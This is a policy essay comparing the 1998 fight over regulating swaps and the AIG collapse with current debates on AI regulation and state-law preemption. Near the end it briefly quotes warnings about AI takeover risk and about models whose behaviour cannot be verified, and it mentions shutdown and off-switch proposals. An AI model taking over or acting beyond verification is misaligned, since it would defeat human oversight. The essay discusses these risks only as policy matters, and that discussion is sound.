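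Stulz, a finance professor at Ohio State University, defends the swaps themselves. Sellers of protection on Lehman had to pay more than 91 cents on the dollar after its bankruptcy, and many people expected chaos. The main industry registry listed $72 billion of these contracts, but only $5.2 billion changed hands because most firms had both bought and sold protection. He also argues that AIG could have lost just as much by borrowing to buy CDO debt, and that it did lose heavily on securities it owned.

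The securities lending losses support Stulz's argument, but selling swaps was easier than buying securities. AIG needed cash to buy securities, and they appeared on its balance sheet. It could sell a swap without putting up any money, and McDonald and Paulson note that the swaps did not appear directly on the balance sheet. Stulz accepts that regulators did not know enough about dealers' exposures in 2008.

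The majority and the dissenters agreed that supervisors had failed to use powers they already had. The majority's "prime example" of inaction was the Federal Reserve, which could have set mortgage-lending standards for the whole country. AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had persuaded the European Union that it could oversee the entire group. The agency's former director, John Reich, told the commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" what AIG owed on its swaps.

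### Would the 1998 measures have reached AIG?

Of the measures Born asked about, reporting best fits what went wrong at AIG. The company's 2006 annual report put its credit default swaps at $483.6 billion in total but gave no breakdown, and AIG first told investors about the swaps on CDOs in August 2007. Regular reports to the CFTC could have revealed those swaps years earlier. It is less clear that anyone would have acted. The Office of Thrift Supervision could already examine the AIG subsidiary that sold the swaps. In July 2007, a week before Goldman first demanded collateral, the agency's staff concluded that the risk in the swaps was too small to measure. The debt they covered was rated AAA, and Moody's put the chance that AAA corporate debt would default within five years at 0.09%.

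A capital rule could have done more only if it had been strict. The CFTC had said in its release that capital requirements might be unnecessary, and bank rules then required little capital against highly rated debt. A similar rule for swaps would have required AIG to hold only a little capital against losses.

McDonald and Paulson compare the losses that AIG did not have to cover with collateral to a loan from its customers. Under stricter collateral terms, AIG would not have had that loan, so the swaps would have been less attractive to sell and the losses would have appeared sooner. But AIG would also have needed cash sooner for the swaps it had already sold.

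Clearing would probably not have helped. In its release, the CFTC asked whether to allow clearing, not whether to require it, and Stulz judges AIG's swaps too specialized for a clearing house to accept. Rules on sales practices would have protected AIG's customers, but they were the ones demanding money from AIG. Rules on internal controls were more relevant, because the commission found that AIG's senior managers did not understand the terms of the swaps. None of these measures would have affected AIG's securities lending.

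Even a well-designed rule had a long way to go from a request for comment in 1998:

1. The CFTC had to propose a rule, take comments again and adopt it. Born had less than a year between the end of the first comment period and her departure.
2. Congress had to let the rule stand. In October 1998 it barred the agency from even proposing one.
3. Born's successors had to keep it. By November 1999 the new chairman had signed the other regulators' recommendation to exclude most financial swaps.
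4. The rule had to cover swaps on mortgage debt, which the release did not mention and some of which might have fallen to the SEC.
5. It had to bind a subsidiary that did much of its business in London.
6. Regulators had to enforce it between 2003 and 2005, when house prices were rising and the swaps looked like easy profit.

The release by itself therefore probably would not have stopped AIG, even if Congress had not intervened. The case that the CFMA made a difference is stronger. Without it, the CFTC and the SEC could have responded as the market in credit default swaps grew from almost nothing, even if they had done nothing in 1999. Dealers would also have remained unsure whether courts would enforce some credit swaps, which might have slowed the market or driven more of it to London.

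Born correctly saw in 1998 that a large and concentrated market was growing without regulators knowing who owed what to whom. In September 2008 that ignorance made the panic worse. But she did not predict the crisis. Her release contained nothing about house prices, mortgage lending or overnight borrowing, and someone who had read it closely in 1998 would not have known to worry about AIG. Her later writing blurs this distinction a little. In the 2011 article she recalls asking whether rules like those for futures would significantly reduce the dangers, but the release was more tentative.

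### What the officials said afterwards

In October 2008 Greenspan told a House committee that the "whole intellectual edifice" behind modern risk management had "collapsed in the summer of last year" (quoted in Stulz). He was less willing to give up his position on derivatives. He conceded that credit default swaps had serious problems, but said the debate in the late 1990s had been about interest rate and currency contracts. Those contracts did make up most of the market at the time, though his own working group's 1999 report had discussed credit swaps.

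Levitt later accepted that the lack of regulation had contributed to the crisis, and he said in PBS's *The Warning* that he could have done much better. Bill Clinton told ABC in April 2010 that his advisers were wrong about derivatives and that he was wrong to listen to them.

Rubin testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had not opposed regulating derivatives and had personally agreed with Born's views, but that industry opposition was too strong to overcome. This is hard to reconcile with his actions in 1998, when he told her she had no jurisdiction and signed a public statement against her. Summers told the commission that regulation of derivatives was "manifestly inadequate" by 2008, though he did not think people could necessarily have foreseen the risks years earlier.

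Greenspan died in June 2026, aged 100. Hughes (2026), in *Greenspan Was the Creator of His Own Disaster*, objected to obituaries that faulted him only for trusting markets too much. He argued that Greenspan used the Federal Reserve's power to promote financial innovation and stood ready to rescue markets when it went wrong. His leading example is the treatment of Born. He writes that she wanted "basic rules," though she had asked questions rather than proposed a program. He also writes that Congress then took away her agency's authority over "the exact instruments that would detonate in 2008." That description fits credit default swaps, but mortgages and overnight loans also contributed to the crisis.

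### The Dodd-Frank Act

Congress reversed most of the CFMA's exclusions in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The act gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over swaps on individual securities. Dealers had to register, hold capital, follow rules of conduct towards customers and report their trades. Standardized swaps had to go through clearing houses, with an exception for ordinary companies hedging business risks, and the agencies had to set collateral requirements for the rest. Congress also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and let regulators place large financial companies like AIG under Federal Reserve supervision. States still may not regulate swaps as insurance.

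In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Gensler (2010) said that the bill would bring comprehensive regulation to the OTC market "for the first time." Gensler, who then chaired the CFTC, had supported the CFMA ten years earlier as a Treasury official.

The rules took years to write, even though Congress had ordered them directly and a recent crisis justified them. The first clearing requirement took effect in March 2013. Collateral rules for uncleared swaps, the kind AIG had sold, began to apply in September 2016, six years after the act. At that pace, a collateral rule begun in 1998 would have taken effect in 2004, when AIG was already selling swaps on CDOs.

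## How the episode is used in AI governance, and whether the comparison holds

Writers on AI governance seldom seem to mention Born, the concept release or the CFMA. More draw on the years before 2008 in general, often to warn about debt in the AI industry or to argue against self-regulation. Born's name has come up mainly because one of her opponents joined the board of an AI company.

### Summers at OpenAI

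OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, chose Lawrence Summers as a director in November 2023, during a struggle over whether Sam Altman would remain its chief executive. According to Axios' *Who is Larry Summers, the controversial pick to join OpenAI's board* (2023), Summers had led the drive to deregulate derivatives in the 1990s, "fighting hard against colleagues like Brooksley Born and Paul Volcker." (Volcker had left the Federal Reserve in 1987.)

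Common Dreams collected harsher reactions. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, called Summers's appointment to OpenAI's board "awful news for humanity," and the economist Nomi Prins ranked him first among those responsible for the 2008 crisis. Her ranking is hard to defend, since mortgage lending and overnight borrowing caused so much of the damage. The worry about his judgment was more reasonable. OpenAI's directors might one day have to hold back a profitable product, and Summers had once opposed Born when she only wanted to ask questions about one. He left the board in November 2025 for an unrelated reason, his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Metz reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (2025).

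Gary Gensler, who supported the CFMA while at the Treasury and later ran the CFTC, has himself issued a warning about AI. In 2023, as chair of the SEC, he predicted that AI would cause a financial crisis unless regulators acted soon. Frazier (2024) judged in *Selling Spirals* that the warning had gone largely unheeded.

### Lessons from finance before 2008

Philipp Paech, who teaches financial law at the London School of Economics, makes the fullest argument from finance. *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* summarizes his working paper for the OECD. He does not mention Born, but his first lesson is close to her complaint that no regulator knew what was happening. Before 2008, firms outside the banking system did some $60 trillion of bank-like business that regulators could barely see. He concludes that governments should impose reporting duties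 on AI and online platforms before anything goes wrong.

Another of Paech's lessons fits 1998 less well. He wants regulators to treat activities that create the same risks alike, whatever their legal form, but swap dealers feared that a court would treat swaps and futures alike. He also thinks AI is harder to govern than finance, because supervisors after 2008 could at least agree that they wanted stability, whereas governments disagree about how to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation.

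Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, allows industry bodies a narrow role in governing AI but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. Born had left open whether they could replace public oversight of swaps.

Senator Elizabeth Warren was warning about AI companies' debt, not the safety of their systems, when she called the parallels with 2008 "striking" in April 2026. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks* (2026), she argues that these companies have borrowed heavily, partly from lightly regulated private funds, on the assumption that revenue will grow enormously. She puts the industry's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and the amount it needs by 2030 at about $2 trillion a year. She fears that the loans will fail and bring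 down banks and pensions. Such a financial crisis and harm from unsafe AI systems could each happen without the other.

The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* likewise applies Greenspan's regret over credit default swaps to bank capital rules during the AI boom, not to AI systems. *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* (Sinha, 2025) cites a Federal Reserve governor's observation that deregulation came before the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis and the crash of 2008. This pattern is weak evidence on its own, because Congress has also deregulated industries without causing a financial crisis, such as airlines in 1978.

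### The moratorium and later attempts at preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision on state AI laws. The provision would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Senators shortened the term to five years and then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Farlow's *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, dates the decision to July 1, 2025.

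The provision had no federal rules to replace the state ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, reviewed how Congress had handled earlier technologies, from aircraft to genetically modified food, and found that it typically preempts state law only when it supplies a federal replacement. They add that the Supreme Court lets Congress bar states from a field only if Congress itself regulates private conduct. Farlow, by contrast, thinks Congress clearly had the power to enact the moratorium. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the moratorium unprecedented in substance and scope, though it notes that the 1978 airline law also preempted state rules to deregulate.

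The CFMA is another partial precedent, because it overrode state gambling laws for the swaps it excluded without replacing them with federal rules. But those laws were old and had little to do with swaps, whereas the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws they had recently written for AI.

Supporters of preemption kept trying after the Senate vote. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, as the Center for American Progress noted in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) follows the executive branch's attempts over the next year:

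| Date | Attempt | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | An executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones | Cannot repeal a state law; the task force has to win in court |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None unless Congress acts |
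| July 1, 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state AI laws, such as Colorado's | Still a proposal in late November |

Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law. No court had settled the matter by the end of November 2026. Colorado, facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, replaced its broad AI law in May with a version based on notices. EPIC said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the original law well before the executive order.

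The main bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so the version that passes, if any does, may be quite different from the 2025 moratorium.

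### The internet as the opposite precedent

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, draws the opposite lesson from the same administration and period. In 1997 the Clinton White House adopted a policy that the private sector should lead the growth of online commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. American companies went on to dominate the internet. Thierer credits their success to this light regulation and wants the same approach for AI.

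The October 1998 spending law that stopped Born also barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, so the two precedents are closer in time than either side usually mentions. On most accounts, officials who distrusted regulation were wrong about swaps, but they may have been right about the internet.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that Congress never properly regulated the online markets on which AI now depends, and that this led to concentrated power and business practices that outsiders cannot see. Online retail also differed from the swap market because customers of an online shop that closed in 2000 could go elsewhere, while the trading partners of a failed swap dealer lost their protection. Paech points out that much of the economy may come to rely on a handful of AI suppliers. To that extent,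 AI resembles the swap market more than early online retail.

The government also kept studying the internet while regulating it lightly. In June 1998, the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress on how websites collected personal data, including from children. Congress responded with a children's online privacy law, passed as part of the same spending law that barred the CFTC from acting on swaps. Thierer's precedent therefore supports restraint in writing rules but gives little support to a ban on inquiry.

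### How close the two cases are

Born ran an agency with a statute, an enforcement staff and an arguable claim to jurisdiction, so the other regulators had to go to Congress to stop her. AI has no dedicated federal regulator. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes the government's AI testing center as a voluntary program inside the Commerce Department with a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. In this respect, AI in 2026 looks more like swaps after the CFMA than swaps in 1998. An official who spoke up would also have less protection than Born had because, as Kornbluh notes, the Supreme Court has since allowed presidents to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will.

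The 1998 bar also stopped a federal agency from even proposing a rule on qualifying swaps, whereas the AI moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on AI. The moratorium would not have kept Congress or a federal agency from studying AI, and it probably would not have affected the bodies that sixteen states set up in 2024 to examine AI's effects. But states often learn about an industry by making companies report to them, and the moratorium would have blocked reporting laws that singled out AI. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Born's case than the moratorium was, because two of its three areas, transparency and incident reporting, concern what companies must disclose. Whether the act would leave officials knowing less depends on how much disclosure the federal rules require.

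On legal certainty, Born's opponents had a better argument than the moratorium's supporters. A court ruling against swaps could have undone contracts that firms had already signed. AI companies object to a patchwork of state rules, which would raise their future costs but not cancel past deals. Most of the state rules were also narrow. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 state AI laws in 2024, including bans on AI-generated child abuse images. Only Colorado had put extensive requirements on developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins still see a good case for federal rules on developing large models, because companies build a model once and sell it everywhere.

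The swap industry opposed Born almost unanimously, whereas AI companies are divided and some of the most serious warnings come from inside them. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, on "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Kornbluh also quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company tells investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify." No leading swap dealer was saying anything like this in 1998. Such statements are more credible because they come from people with money at stake in AI, although a company also has legal reasons to list risks in a filing and may gain from making its product sound powerful.

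However, a company can warn about AI without asking for regulation. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) complains that AI companies warn of danger and then ask for more room to regulate themselves. Their September 2026 accord with the White House was only "morally binding," and Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it leaves them free to define their own oversight. The securities firms that voluntarily sent figures to the CFTC in the 1990s could similarly choose what regulators saw.

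The largest difference is that the harm from AI could be irreversible. Warren puts the household wealth lost in the 2008 crisis at nearly $20 trillion, but Congress could still pass the Dodd-Frank Act afterwards. Norm Ai's *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI* reports that Dan Berkovitz, a former CFTC commissioner, observed at a 2025 forum that major American financial laws have followed crises. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no later law. This makes early action more valuable, but Born's story is not evidence of how likely such a loss is, because nothing in it was irreversible in that sense.

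### Whether governments are dismissing AI warnings

President Trump's statements about AI in the fall of 2026 were mixed. On September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Kornbluh, a critic of the administration, quotes him as saying in China that the country opposes "anything to control" the technology. She adds that he did not threaten agency action until late November, when he sought to make companies use the name "Super Intelligence."

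Congress has been more receptive than it was to Born. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, September 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate, though Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus on how. Kornbluh lists proposals to ban AI systems that improve themselves, require an off switch for the most powerful models and make companies report safety incidents. None was law when she wrote. An expert report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

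The European Union went further and passed a comprehensive AI Act, but in May 2026 its lawmakers agreed to postpone the toughest duties on high-risk systems, some of them until 2028. Paech notes that systems in use before the new deadlines will be exempt, which gives companies time to entrench practices that regulators may later want to change.

Trump has therefore dismissed AI warnings in some of his remarks, but the wider response has not been dismissive. Congress sided with Born's opponents in 1998, whereas the Senate voted almost unanimously in 2025 to let states keep enforcing their AI laws. Many officials now take AI warnings seriously but have not turned them into binding rules, which is a different problem from the one Born faced.

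### The warnings people forget

Born is famous because a crisis followed. Suppose officials raise 100 alarms about new industries, their colleagues overrule all of them, and 10 turn out to be right. Journalists and historians write about the 10. Someone who knows only those cases will conclude that overruled officials are usually right, even though they were right only one time in ten. Born's story shows that experts and industry can both be wrong, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

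A less famous case followed much the same course. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Food companies objected, and Congress overrode the state with a far weaker federal standard less than a month after the law took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins report a broad expert consensus that the food posed no additional risk, and few people now cite Vermont's law as a warning that Congress should have heeded.

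Thierer's precedent has the same weakness, since he chose the internet knowing that it had flourished. A forgotten warning may also have been correct, because a warning can look unnecessary after a government acts on it and prevents the harm. Some cases are still open. If no AI-driven financial crisis arrives, hardly anyone will remember that Gensler predicted one.

Those who invoke Born can reasonably reply that her case for asking questions never depended on her being right about a crash. If a warning has a one in ten chance of being correct, banning a technology because of it may be a mistake, but requiring companies to report what they know can still be worthwhile. Reporting is a relatively small burden if the warning is false, and it helps officials find out sooner if the warning is true.

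Born's opponents argued in 1998 that even asking questions about swaps was harmful, because it could cast doubt on whether the contracts were legal. That objection does not carry over to AI, since asking a company how its model behaves does not make the model illegal. AI companies can still object that reports take time and might reveal trade secrets, but an agency can limit what it asks for and keep the answers confidential.

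Asking questions is also not enough. AIG's federal supervisor had the power to examine the company's swaps but missed the danger, so an AI agency would need staff able to understand the answers. Among current proposals, the reply supports a duty to report safety incidents much better than it supports a ban on self-improving AI. The ban needs evidence about AI itself, which the derivatives episode can't provide.
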